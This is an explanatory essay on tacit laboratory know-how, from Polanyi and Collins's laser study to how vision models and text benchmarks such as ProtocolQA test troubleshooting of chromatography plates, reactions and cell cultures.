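# Visual and hands-on laboratory know-how, and whether multimodal AI models can capture it

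## Know-how that written protocols leave out

Laboratory science depends on a good deal of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a skilled person has but has not put into words, or cannot. A protocol, the written recipe for an experiment, gives materials, quantities, temperatures and times. An experienced chemist or biologist following it also notices when a mixture turns the wrong colour, the spots on a chromatography plate smear, or a flask of cells goes cloudy. Noticing such signs matters most in troubleshooting, which means finding out why an experiment failed and what to change.

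Many current AI models are multimodal, meaning they take images or video as well as text, so whether they can do some of that noticing has become a practical question. The question also matters for safety, because some people have long argued that a lack of tacit knowledge keeps novices from succeeding at difficult laboratory work, even with full instructions.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He set it out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and put it most famously in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that most people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others, but hardly anyone can say how. Polanyi went on to make the much broader claim that all knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. The narrower claim is enough for the laboratory, where people often recognize something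 at once and can explain why only later, if at all.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has studied physicists since the early 1970s. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps each from being explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge, also called weak tacit knowledge, is know-how that people could write down but usually do not, or that is hard to find. They may want to keep it secret, or nobody may have realised that it matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example from the early days of a gas laser. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor joined by a lead to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was heavy, about the size of a car battery, so anyone working from the diagram put it on the bench. This required a long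 lead, whose high inductance (tendency to resist sudden changes in current) prevented the laser from firing. Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied its arrangement, mounting the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. They could get this right without thinking about inductance, and the explanation was published only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill of the hands and senses that people acquire by practice. Collins's usual example is riding a bicycle. A laboratory equivalent is using a pipette, a hand-held device for measuring out small volumes of liquid. A beginner can read that the plunger has two stops, but learns to find the first one by feel only through repetition.

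Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and its members learn it by living and talking among colleagues. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. One of them said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they ignored it. Their reasons included an unknown journal, an unknown author, something off in the style, and citations that ran in a closed circle. Collins and Thorne remark that one could try to turn the citation pattern into a numerical index, but that nobody would know where to set the threshold.

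A single judgement at the bench can combine these kinds of tacit knowledge. A cell biologist who decides that a culture looks unhealthy may be using a sign that somebody could easily have written down, a trained eye, and a local sense of how much untidiness is normal. The distinction matters for AI because weak tacit knowledge, the kind that could easily be written down, gets published over time, and a model trained on text can then learn it. Collins and Thorne accept this, but add that research keeps producing new know-how of the same kind, so the written record always lags.

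### The laboratories that tried to copy a laser

The capacitor story is part of a study Collins did at the start of his career. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Gas lasers give more power at higher pressure, but the electrical discharge then tends to collapse into an arc. The TEA laser avoids this with pulses too short for an arc to form, fired across the tube instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser early in 1970, after two years of military secrecy. The equipment cost between about £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

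In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed members of all of them. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser, and many needed further visits after a first failure. Collins mapped twelve such transfers of know-how, four of which involved people moving for a longer stay. In every case the source had built a working laser. Two scientists told him of failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built one.

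One British group made what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run or explain why, and gave up. Groups could also waste effort on precision they did not need. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the job impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. The written information was correct but misleading because it did not show which details mattered.

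Scientists left some information out of the literature on purpose. Laboratories competed, and scientists described answering a visitor's questions while volunteering nothing; one said he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." Much of the study therefore concerns weak tacit knowledge, which is what people chose to leave out or had not yet understood themselves, and it does not isolate what *cannot* be written down. Collins allowed that somebody might one day build the laser from published instructions alone, and mentioned a new and unusually detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build from it, but had begun by telephoning the article's authors. Collins also acknowledged that a new experimental field suited his argument unusually well.

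In a later case that looks similar, Western laboratories long failed to match a Moscow group's measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Collins (2001) attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge of how to make the measurement. Doubts about the Russian figures ended only after the two sides had made measurements together.

### Talking like a practitioner

If know-how passes between people partly through talk, someone might learn to talk about a practice without learning to do it. Collins thought this had happened to him. From the mid-1990s he spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, and found that he could argue with them about their detectors although he could not have built or run one. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) use the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it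 out, and "contributory expertise" for the ability to do the work.

The standard is high. In 2000 Collins argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had reduced the noise enough that making the arms a hundred times longer would give the detectors the sensitivity they needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had been run with the light recycled to raise its power, as the large detectors would require. It had not. Barish then agreed that this configuration could introduce new noise, though he thought dealing with it was a matter of routine engineering.

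Collins and Evans conjecture that a person with only interactional expertise can, in principle, do as well as a full practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this the strong interactional hypothesis. They do not extend it to the work itself; discussing a practical skill, such as riding a bicycle, is not enough to learn it.

### The imitation game

They tested the conjecture by adapting the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing modelled his test for machine intelligence. A judge from a particular group puts written questions to two hidden players, one who belongs to the group and answers naturally, and one who only pretends to belong. The judge typically asks six to eight questions, then says which player is which. A judge who cannot tell them apart will be right half the time, so a success rate near 50% means the pretenders talk like members.

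The first experiments, begun in 2004, used colour-blind people, who hear others talk about colour all their lives. When they pretended to have normal colour vision, judges who did have it could only guess from conversation who was pretending (Mind Hacks, *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, 2008). When people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges had an advantage because they knew the common misconceptions about colour blindness. One is that colour-blind drivers read traffic lights only by the position of the lamp, so a question about traffic lights could expose a pretender.

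Experiments with blind people gave the same lopsided pattern, with blind players imitating sighted people better than sighted players imitated blind people. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) reproduces an exchange in which a sighted judge asked how finely a person could judge whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or more outside it. The blind player answered well, saying that tennis players are seldom well placed to see and that even a line judge could not detect a millimetre.

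A guess-level result can have other causes, however. Judges may ask weak questions, or the genuine player may answer badly. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, point out both possibilities, and note that the earlier analysis treated answers as independent even where one person had played several roles. Their own version fixed the question. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once imitating the other group, and separate judges read the transcripts one at a time. For each kind of judge Arsal and colleagues estimated sensitivity, d′, which in its simplest form is

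d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where a hit is a genuine report that the judge accepts as genuine, a false alarm is an imitation that the judge accepts, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A judge who accepts 69% of genuine reports and 31% of imitations has a d′ of about 1; one who accepts both equally often has a d′ of 0, which is chance. The measure separates real discrimination from a mere habit of answering "genuine". They too found evidence that people acquire this sort of expertise by immersion in the group that has it.

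The colour-blind result is a problem for any test conducted in words, because the players passed a test about colour without the ability it seemed to measure. A good score on written questions about how a reaction looks therefore cannot, by itself, show whether the person or model answering could recognise the reaction on sight.

### Whether understanding needs practice

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), rejected the idea of interactional expertise. He held that understanding comes from skilled physical engagement with the world, so nobody can fully understand a practice without being good at it. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima made an empirical objection in 2016. They argued that everyone said to have learned a practice through language alone had also spent time around it, as Collins had when he toured the detector sites.

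Collins and Evans reply that Dreyfus and his followers confuse what a group needs with what each member needs. There would be no language of tennis if nobody played, but it does not follow that every fluent speaker must play. Specialists in a large project coordinate with colleagues whose work they could never do themselves, and it is hard to see how they could do so except through shared talk. Collins and Evans say that being near the work helps people learn faster but is not necessary. Their best evidence is the experiment with blind players, which they set up expecting the strong hypothesis to fail.

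That evidence is suggestive but rather thin. The players had lost their sight in early childhood rather than at birth, and Collins and Evans concede that the hypothesis is very hard to prove or disprove. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) also partly conceded the point for machines. A disabled person who learns about a practice through conversation still has a human brain, which evolved along with human bodies. A computer does not, and Collins left open whether it would need something like a body and senses. This disagreement matters less for laboratory testing than it seems, because both sides accept that talk alone does not teach anyone to do the work.

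Language models have restarted the argument. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can acquire tacit knowledge in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) explains that this sense concerns how a system's internal states are structured and how systematically they cause its behaviour. Collins and Thorne reply that scientists' judgements at the research front come from conversation in small closed groups, which models have no access to. These claims are compatible, since a model could have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense and still lack what scientists learn from those conversations. Neither claim settles whether a given model can spot a contaminated flask, which has to be tested by showing it one.

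### How researchers test an AI model

Researchers usually write a set of questions for the model and score it on the share of its answers that match an answer key. For tacit know-how, the answer key records expert judgement, and experts can disagree or be wrong.

A score means little without the chance level, which is the score that pure guessing would earn. On a question with four options and one right answer, it is 25%. If the task is to mark every true statement in a list of five, someone who tosses a coin for each statement will get all five right about 3% of the time (1 in 32). A common correction rescales the score *s* against the chance level *c* as (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), so 40% on a four-option test becomes 20% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Luck also affects scores on small tests. On 100 four-option questions, a pure guesser will often score four points above or below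 25%.

The other reference point is the expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same questions. This score depends heavily on the test conditions and on how closely the questions match the specialists' field. Specialists answering questions in their own narrow field, with time and internet access, will do better than specialists answering in a neighbouring field under time pressure, so a model that "beats experts" may have beaten either group.

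When a text-only evaluation asks about a chromatography plate, the question writer has already looked at the plate, decided which features matter and described them in words. A multimodal test supplies a photograph or video, and the model must identify those features itself. It can therefore make a perception error, which means misreading the image despite having the knowledge and reasoning needed to answer correctly. A multimodal model that answers in text is called a vision-language model.

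A model may be able to answer a question about a picture without using the picture. The wording of the question may reveal the answer, or the most likely fault may be easy to guess from the type of experiment. Researchers can check for this with an image-removed control, in which they ask the same question without the image. If a model scores 60% with the photographs and 55% without them, most of its score came from the text.

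## Judging a chromatography plate, a reaction and a cell culture

Most judgements at the bench have four steps. The experimenter notices something, compares it with what should have happened, works out a likely cause, and chooses what to do next. With practice people do all this in seconds, but separating the steps is useful because a person or a model can be good at one and bad at another. For example, a student may know what causes smearing on a chromatography plate but fail to notice that their own plate is smeared.

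### Spots on a plate

Thin-layer chromatography (TLC) is a quick test that separates the compounds in a mixture into spots. The plate is a sheet of glass, metal or plastic thinly coated with a solid, usually silica or alumina. A chemist dots a little of the mixture near the bottom and stands the plate in a shallow pool of solvent, which climbs the coating as water climbs a paper towel. CU Boulder's teaching-lab guide *Thin Layer Chromatography (TLC)* explains that each compound spends some of its time stuck to the coating and the rest dissolved in the moving solvent. Compounds that stick less travel further.

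Most organic compounds are colourless, so the chemist looks at the plate under an ultraviolet lamp. The coating contains a dye that glows under the lamp, and many compounds show up as dark spots where they block the glow. Others stay invisible and need a chemical stain, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *TLC-The Basics*.

To describe a spot, chemists use the retention factor, R_f, and measure both distances from the line where the sample started:

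R_f = distance moved by the spot ÷ distance moved by the solvent

Suppose the solvent has moved 5.0 cm and there are two spots, at 3.0 cm and 1.5 cm. Their retention factors are 3.0/5.0 = 0.60 and 1.5/5.0 = 0.30. These numbers are enough for some decisions. Chemists often use TLC to choose a solvent for column chromatography, which separates larger amounts on the same principle. CU Boulder recommends a solvent that puts the wanted compound between 0.25 and 0.35, and at least 0.20 away from its nearest neighbour. If the lower spot is the wanted compound, this solvent meets both criteria.

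A compound's retention factor also depends on the solvent, the coating, the temperature and the amount of sample, so chemists run a known sample beside the unknown one on the same plate. If the two factors differ, the compounds are different, but matching factors mean only that the compounds are probably the same.

Suppose the lower spot has a long tail, with a faint third mark just above it. A student who measures only the two obvious spots will still write down 0.60 and 0.30. An experienced chemist notices the tail, because a modest amount of a single compound should leave a compact spot. CU Boulder gives three possible causes for a streak: too much sample, many compounds running together, or an experiment that went badly. To narrow these down, the chemist can dilute the sample and run another plate. If the streak shrinks to a spot, the first plate had too much sample on it. If the streak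 persists, the problem is probably in the mixture itself. The faint mark could be an impurity, leftover starting material or a splash from something else on the bench, and running the starting material alongside would help to identify it.

The shape of a spot can help explain what went wrong. A smear, or a crescent that curves upward, often means that the compound is a strong acid or base, and a few drops of acid or ammonia in the solvent may correct the shape. A crescent that curves downward suggests that the chemist damaged the coating while applying the sample. Spots also widen as they climb, so samples that start too close together can run into each other. One broad spot may therefore contain two compounds, or material from two neighbouring lanes. LibreTexts' *TLC Procedure* adds that solvent often travels slightly faster near the edges of the plate.

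A plate with no spots is harder to diagnose. The sample may have been too dilute, the compound may not show under ultraviolet light, or the reaction may have made nothing. The solvent pool may also have been deep enough to cover the starting line, so that the sample dissolved into the pool instead of climbing the plate. A photograph of the blank plate looks the same in every case, so the chemist has to remember how deep the solvent was.

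Almost all of this advice is free online, but it doesn't help a model that cannot tell a tail from a spot. Programs trained on labelled examples of a single kind of image have been able to do some similar tasks for years. *Visual Recognition of Paper Analytical Device Images for Detection of Falsified Pharmaceuticals* (Banerjee, Sweet and colleagues, 2017) describes neural networks of this kind that read paper test cards whose colours reveal fake medicines. People need training and practice to read the cards accurately. The best networks averaged over 94% accuracy, but they only had to assign each card to a known category, which is easier than explaining an unfamiliar smear.

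### A reaction that turns cloudy

A reaction can change colour, go cloudy, form a solid or give off gas, and it can do any of these too early or too late. One common school experiment shows most of these signs. Sodium thiosulfate reacts with dilute hydrochloric acid to give salt, water, sulfur dioxide gas and solid sulfur:

Na₂S₂O₃ + 2HCl → 2NaCl + H₂O + SO₂ + S

The reaction between thiosulfate and acid produces fine particles of sulfur that cloud the liquid. *Investigation of the factors affecting the rate of reaction*, a guide from the Welsh exam board WJEC, uses the speed of clouding to measure the reaction rate. In the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The effect of concentration on reaction rate*, students stand the flask on a paper cross, look down through the liquid, and stop the clock when the cross disappears. The thiosulfate solution is low hazard, but the reaction also releases sulfur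 dioxide, a sharp-smelling, irritating gas. *The thiosulfate-acid reaction*, from the British school science advisory service CLEAPSS, therefore describes a small-scale version that reduces the fumes.

Suppose the cross usually disappears after 60 seconds, and today it is still visible after 120. Anyone who knows the usual time can notice the delay. Most likely, one of the solutions was colder or weaker than it should have been, so the student would check the temperature and the label on the bottle, then repeat the run. A single photograph would help little, because a slow reaction after 120 seconds can look just like a normal one after 40.

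A video records the timing of a change, and the Royal Society of Chemistry notes that logging the whole change tends to give more detail than a single endpoint. *From Eyes to Cameras to Kinetics* (Barrington, Donnachie and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this with an ordinary camera. It notes that chemists' notebooks are full of remarks such as "solution turned dark", which rarely become data. People also judge colour poorly when the lighting varies. The paper's example is the 2015 argument over whether a dress in a photograph was white and gold or blue and black.

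Their program, Kineticolor, averages the colour inside a chosen area of each video frame. It expresses that colour as three numbers: lightness (L), a position between green and red (a), and a position between blue and yellow (b). The change since the first frame is the straight-line distance between the two colours:

ΔE = √[(L₂ − L₁)² + (a₂ − a₁)² + (b₂ − b₁)²]

If a solution gets darker by 4 units and yellower by 3, and nothing else changes, the total colour change, ΔE, is 5, which counts as a minor shift. A change below 1 is invisible, and one above 10 is usually obvious. The drawbacks of ΔE are that it depends on which frame comes first and doesn't show the direction of the change.

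How well colour tracks the chemistry varies from one reaction to another. Barrington and colleagues filmed a reaction whose palladium catalyst breaks down in air, turning from yellow to black. The measured colour change (ΔE) rose with the amount of product at first but levelled off before the reaction finished, so a chemist relying on colour would have stopped too early. Colour was a better guide when they made peptides, short chains of amino acids. Chemists commonly allow two to three hours for each link, but the colour showed that most links were complete within 30 to 45 minutes. Stopping then cut the total time for a short peptide by 66%, with similar yield and purity.

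Timing can also distinguish samples that end up looking alike. In one colour test for illegal drugs, amphetamine, methamphetamine and MDMA produced similar final colours, but at different speeds.

Cloudiness, layers and solids are harder to assess with a camera, partly because glass bends and reflects light. In *Phase-Interface Instance Segmentation as a Visual Sensor for Laboratory Process Monitoring*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to outline the boundaries between gases, liquids and solids in 23 kinds of glassware. They had 3,668 images and kept 729 for the final test. They scored the program by average precision, which combines how many boundaries it finds with how many of its finds are real. The program scored 84.4% when an outline had to overlap the reference outline by at least half to count as correct (the shared area divided by the combined area). Its average score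 across increasingly strict overlap requirements was 58.4%.

About 94% of the boundaries the program marked were real, but it found only about 75% of those present. Missed boundaries are a bigger problem than false ones for someone watching for an unexpected layer. The hardest case was one clear, colourless liquid on top of another, where the only cues are faint reflections and distortions. Li and colleagues consider this nearly unsolvable from a single ordinary photograph, and suggest special lighting, several camera angles or video.

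They also ran the program on a video of sodium acetate, the salt in reusable hand warmers, crystallising from solution. The area of solid rose steadily, as expected, apart from one sudden jump caused by an edit in the video. Someone looking only at the graph could easily have mistaken the jump for a chemical change.

Small, clear crystals cause a similar problem. In *Streamlining the automated discovery of porous organic cages*, chemists used a camera to sort reaction mixtures by brightness into dissolved and not dissolved. When the camera's results differed from the researchers' judgments, these crystals were typically the reason.

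Programs that detect crystals in images have done well when trained on enough labelled pictures. The network in *Classification of crystallization outcomes using deep convolutional neural networks* (2018) could find 98.7% of the images that contained crystals, while wrongly flagging just under 19% of those that did not. In a batch of 1,000 images with crystals in 100, it would find about 99 of them and wrongly flag up to about 170 others. This makes it useful for a first sort if a person then checks the flagged images.

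An earlier network scored 97% on crystals and 96% on everything else in a set of 85,188 images whose labels several experts agreed on. That set left out disputed images, where a second opinion would be most useful.

### A flask of cells

Cells in culture grow in a nutrient liquid called medium. It often contains phenol red, a dye that turns yellow in acid and pinkish purple in alkaline conditions. Dying cells and many contaminating microbes make the medium acidic, so biologists treat yellow medium as a warning (Weiskirchen, Schröder and colleagues, 2023, *A Beginner's Guide to Cell Culture*).

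*Improve your success with fish cell lines* recommends checking a culture first with the naked eye, for yellow medium, cloudiness or a film on the surface, and then with a phase-contrast microscope, which makes transparent cells easier to see. If contamination is obvious to the naked eye, the biologist should sterilise the culture and throw it away. If the flask looks normal but something seems wrong under the microscope, the biologist has more options, such as testing for contamination by switching to medium without antibiotics and seeing whether anything grows and turns it yellow.

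Yellow medium alone is not enough to judge a cell culture. *Protocol for lipid mediator profiling and phenotyping*, which covers growing human immune cells, treats the colour as normal when there are many cells, because their waste products are acidic. Such a culture would need only fresh medium. If most of the cells are dead, the same colour may mean contamination, and the culture might have to be discarded.

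Under the microscope, the biologist looks at the cells' shape and how densely they cover the surface. Some types are long and thin, and others are polygonal. A change in shape, slow growth or many floating dead cells can be signs of contamination. To recognise a change, the biologist has to know what these cells normally look like and how many there were at the last check.

Specks are also a common source of confusion, because they may be solids that have come out of the medium or the remains of dead cells. In *Cell Culture Assistive Application for Precipitation Image Diagnosis*, Yasuno (2024) built a detector for them from 6,000 image patches without specks and 600 with. The specks were only 10 to 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, or roughly four to seven pixels in the original images. Shrinking a whole image to a typical input size for a neural network would have reduced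 each speck to about one pixel, so Yasuno cut the images into squares at full resolution. An experienced biologist's judgements served as the correct answers in the final check. Another biologist might have judged somewhat differently, since Yasuno notes that people's judgements of such specks vary with experience.

People can't detect mycoplasmas, tiny bacteria without a cell wall, by looking at a cell culture. Weiskirchen and colleagues explain that mycoplasmas are too small to see with a standard light microscope, do not make the medium cloudy, and often barely slow the cells' growth. But they can alter the cells' DNA and metabolism enough to ruin an experiment.

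Wehbe, Vezzalini and Cinque (2018), in *Detection of mycoplasma in contaminated mammalian cell culture using FTIR microspectroscopy*, compared clean cultures of a human brain tumour cell line with cultures deliberately contaminated at two levels. After a day they saw no clear difference under an ordinary light microscope, although the heavily contaminated cells had grown a little more slowly. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect, found contamination at both levels. A commercial biochemical kit found only the heavier contamination.

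Mycoplasma contamination is not visible in those photographs, so a model that classified the cultures as clean would be wrong without having made a perception error. The correct response is to request a mycoplasma test.

Staining the DNA with a fluorescent dye makes mycoplasmas visible as tiny bright specks around the cell nuclei. *Rapid and sensitive mycoplasma detection system using image-based deep learning* (Iseoka, Sasai and colleagues, 2021) describes a program to find them, developed using about 5,000 original microscope images, 4,000 from contaminated cultures and 1,000 from clean ones. In one comparison, the samples had started with 0, 5, 10 or 100 colony-forming units, a count of live microbes. The program classified all four levels correctly, while two experts counting manually missed the contamination at the 5-unit level and wrongly flagged the clean level.

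Another comparison used two species of mycoplasma and no 5-unit samples. The program and both experts classified every sample correctly, while a novice wrongly flagged one clean sample as contaminated. The people took two to four hours per species, and the program took four or five minutes. With so few samples, the difference in accuracy is only suggestive, but the program was much faster. It also relied on someone deciding to stain the cells.

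### What a photograph can carry

The three examples differ in how much of the evidence fits in one picture.

| | In one photograph | Only over time | Only by handling, smell or another test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLC plate | Position, shape and darkness of spots; a crooked solvent front | Whether starting material fades from one plate to the next | Whether dilution removes a streak; whether a stain reveals hidden compounds |
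| Reaction | Colour, cloudiness, layers, visible solids | Speed, brief colour changes, when the change stops | Smell, warmth, thickness of the mixture |
| Cell culture | Colour of the medium, cloudiness, cell shape and density | Growth rate, change since the last check | How firmly cells stick to the flask; mycoplasma |

Even the first column assumes that somebody has decided to take a picture and chosen the right lamp, focus and angle. In everyday work, people tend to photograph a plate or a flask because it already looks odd to them, so they have done part of the noticing before a model receives the photograph. Handling is a separate skill. A person can recognise a healthy culture and still ruin it while moving it to a new flask, which is a reason to have novices work at a real bench, as the research group Active Site did in a large trial.

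### General-purpose models and dried salt drops

The programs described so far each learned one kind of picture from hundreds or thousands of examples. A multimodal model might do similar work with a few examples and plain English instructions. Dangi, Dangi and Steinbock (2025), in *Evaluation of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini's Vision Capabilities for Compositional Analysis*, tested this with drops of salt solution, which leave irregular but characteristic patterns when they dry. They gave the two OpenAI models five labelled photographs of each of 12 salts, then asked them to name the salt in new photographs, 200 for each salt.

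GPT-4o answered 57.2% of the questions correctly and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 10.5%, against a chance level of 8.3%. After the usual correction for guessing, which sets chance at 0% and a perfect score at 100%, GPT-4o scored 53% and GPT-4o-mini about 2%. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer, sodium phosphate, to more than half of the questions.

GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely between salts. It identified sodium dihydrogen phosphate in all 200 photographs, but recognised potassium chloride and potassium bromide in only about 5 out of 200 each. It usually called both of them sodium chloride, and Dangi and colleagues note that the three patterns also look very similar to people.

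Specialised programs did much better. One from the same research groups reduced each photograph to 16 measurements and reached 90% accuracy on twelve salts, using 6,000 images. Another used more than 23,000 images and reached 98.6% on seven salts. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o had only five examples of each salt. A third program may be a fairer comparison. It had 14 training images for each of 42 salts and was right 75% of the time, which was still better than GPT-4o even though it had more salts to choose from.

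Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the 57% is mainly of historical interest. Work on drying patterns has continued with specialised methods. For example, *Machine Learning Based Identification of Solvents from Post-Desiccation Patterns* (2026) applies machine learning to the related problem of identifying the solvent from the pattern left after drying.

Researchers now give general-purpose models much longer tasks. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on complete scientific analyses, in which the model writes and runs its own code and submits tables, figures and a report. One task is to read a TLC plate that tracks a Suzuki coupling, a widely used reaction for joining two carbon-based fragments. Three of the plate's eight lanes hold the starting material, the product, and both together for comparison. The other five hold samples that a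 chemist would take from the reaction between 0 and 120 minutes.

The starting line and the solvent front are deliberately tilted, so a model cannot use one solvent distance for the whole plate. If the solvent has moved 5.0 cm in one lane and 4.6 cm in another, a spot 3.0 cm above the starting line has a retention factor of 0.60 in the first lane and 0.65 in the second. The model has to find the spots, measure how dark they are, work out how far the reaction has gone, and recommend when to stop it.

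Su and colleagues give no separate score for this plate. Across all 23 analytical chemistry tasks, the best average score was 87.6 out of 100, but only one model completed any task in full, and it completed just one. A task counts as complete only if every file, number and figure meets the requirements, so a model can read a plate correctly and still fail the task because of its report.

The instructions for the TLC task also remove much of the need for judgement. They give the range in which each compound should appear and the rule for deciding when the reaction is finished, so the model mainly has to notice and measure. A cell-culture task in the same collection leaves the model even less to do, because the experimenter has already drawn the edge of the gap in white on each of the 18 microscope photographs of cells spreading into it.

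## ProtocolQA: failed experiments described in words

ProtocolQA uses only text. It began as part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tests that the AI-for-science laboratory FutureHouse released in 2024. For each question, the writer puts a mistake into a published protocol and describes the result of following the altered version. The model has to say how to fix the protocol. The original version of the test was multiple choice.

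In *LABBench2*, the follow-up to LAB-Bench, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) call multiple choice a concession that made grading easier. Their successor test, ProtocolQA2, has 125 tasks, uses longer protocols and gives no answer options. An expert alters a protocol so that the experiment would clearly fail, for example by changing an incubation temperature, and then makes up a matching scenario and result. The failure in the question is therefore the expert's prediction, and nobody has to run the altered protocol.

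OpenAI had already made its own open-ended version by turning 108 of the original questions into short-answer ones, which are harder because a model cannot work backwards from the options. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the inserted errors as "egregious", but the 19 people OpenAI tested, all with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, had a median score of only 42%. Their consensus score was 54%. A consensus score usually takes the experts' most common answer to each question, and that answer can be right even when half of them are wrong.

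A median of 42% on egregious errors is surprisingly low. Some of the scientists were probably working outside their own specialities. They may also have proposed sensible fixes that were not in the answer key, since one bad result can have several causes.

### Model scores on ProtocolQA

In August 2025 every model that OpenAI tested scored below the experts' median, including o3, its best at the time. By July 2026 its best model had roughly matched that median. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models reports 43.5% for the strongest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 47 right answers out of 108. With so few questions, luck alone could move that score by four or five points. OpenAI still compares its models with the 54% figure, but now calls it the 80th percentile of the experts instead of their consensus. Under the new description, beating 54% would mean outscoring most individual experts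 rather than their pooled answer.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports much higher scores: 79.6% for Grok 4.6 and 87.0% for the older Grok 4.5. Those percentages match 86 and 94 right answers out of 108, so xAI probably used the same number of questions. Grok 4.5 probably isn't twice as good at troubleshooting as GPT-5.6 Sol, and differences in how the companies ran the test may explain much of the gap. OpenAI asks how to fix the procedure, whereas xAI asks for the single most important mistake. Laurent and colleagues included an instruction like xAI's in ProtocolQA2 because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes at once, and a grader could reasonably mark such a list wrong. OpenAI also blocks certain websites when its models search the internet during the test and checks their searches for cheating, which matters for questions based on well-known protocols.

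### What the question writer has already done

The main objection to ProtocolQA as a test of practical know-how is that whoever describes the failed result has already noticed it, so the test doesn't measure whether the model could notice it. This objection applies whatever a model scores.

In an invented example, a question writer takes a protocol for thin-layer chromatography (TLC) and deletes the step where the student dilutes the sample before putting it on the plate. The writer then says that the lower spot came out with a long tail and asks what the student should change. The answer is to dilute the sample. Anyone who has read a teaching guide to TLC can answer this, because too much sample is a standard explanation for a tail.

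Now suppose the student has only the plate. The lower spot has a tail, there is a faint third mark above it, the solvent has climbed higher on one side, and the lamp leaves a bright reflection across the middle. The student has to notice the tail and decide that it matters more than the other three features. The written question leaves those three out. Even the word "tail" helps, because a guide would use the same word.

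The written question therefore leaves only the last two of the four steps in a judgement at the bench, finding the cause and choosing what to do. It also reveals that something is definitely wrong and that the fault lies in the written instructions, which an experimenter seldom knows. The groups that failed to build Collins's laser, for example, often had correct instructions. A model might even find the missing dilution step from the usual method for preparing a TLC plate, without using the description of the plate.

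Experiments that present the same task in both words and pictures, such as those in MaCBench, can measure how much this help from the question writer matters.

AI companies disagree about what ProtocolQA measures. OpenAI lists it as a test of "wet lab capabilities" (practical work with chemicals and living material). Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts it under experimental design and has a separate category for knowledge, including tacit knowledge. Meta's label seems closer to what the questions require.

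Reviewers of OpenAI's safety testing in 2025 recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the company's risk thresholds because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a unique safety signal and removing it would leave a major gap. That defence is weaker when scores are high, but it is fair when they are low, because a model that cannot diagnose a fault after somebody has described it is unlikely to be much help with an undescribed one.

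### Colleagues also troubleshoot in words

The best reply to this objection is that scientists often troubleshoot by talking. Someone whose plate has a tail may mention it to a colleague over lunch, and the colleague may solve the problem without seeing the plate. Some of Collins's laser builders got help by telephone. Many scientists now type similar questions into a chatbot, and a text-only evaluation is close to that task.

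ProtocolQA is not quite the same as describing a failed experiment to a colleague, though, because the model has one chance to answer, while a colleague can ask questions first. If a colleague asks whether the result is the same in every lane, the student looks again and may notice something that the first description left out.

The reply also depends on who describes the result. An experienced chemist will report the tail, while a beginner may report only two spots and their retention factors, which aren't enough to diagnose a tail. So a good score on written questions is better evidence that a model can help experienced people than that it can help novices.

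### OpenAI's tests from scientists' own experience

One way to address ProtocolQA's weaknesses is to keep the written format but use knowledge that is harder to find in print, as OpenAI did in 2025 with TroubleshootingBench. Biologists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had personally used, and if a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. They then wrote three questions for each of 52 protocols, 156 in all. Each question introduces a realistic mistake, such as poor technique when breaking up a sample into an even mixture, and describes the failed result.

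These questions can therefore cover handling mistakes as well as mistakes in the instructions. But the question writer has to describe the handling mistake and its result in words, so the model does not have to detect either.

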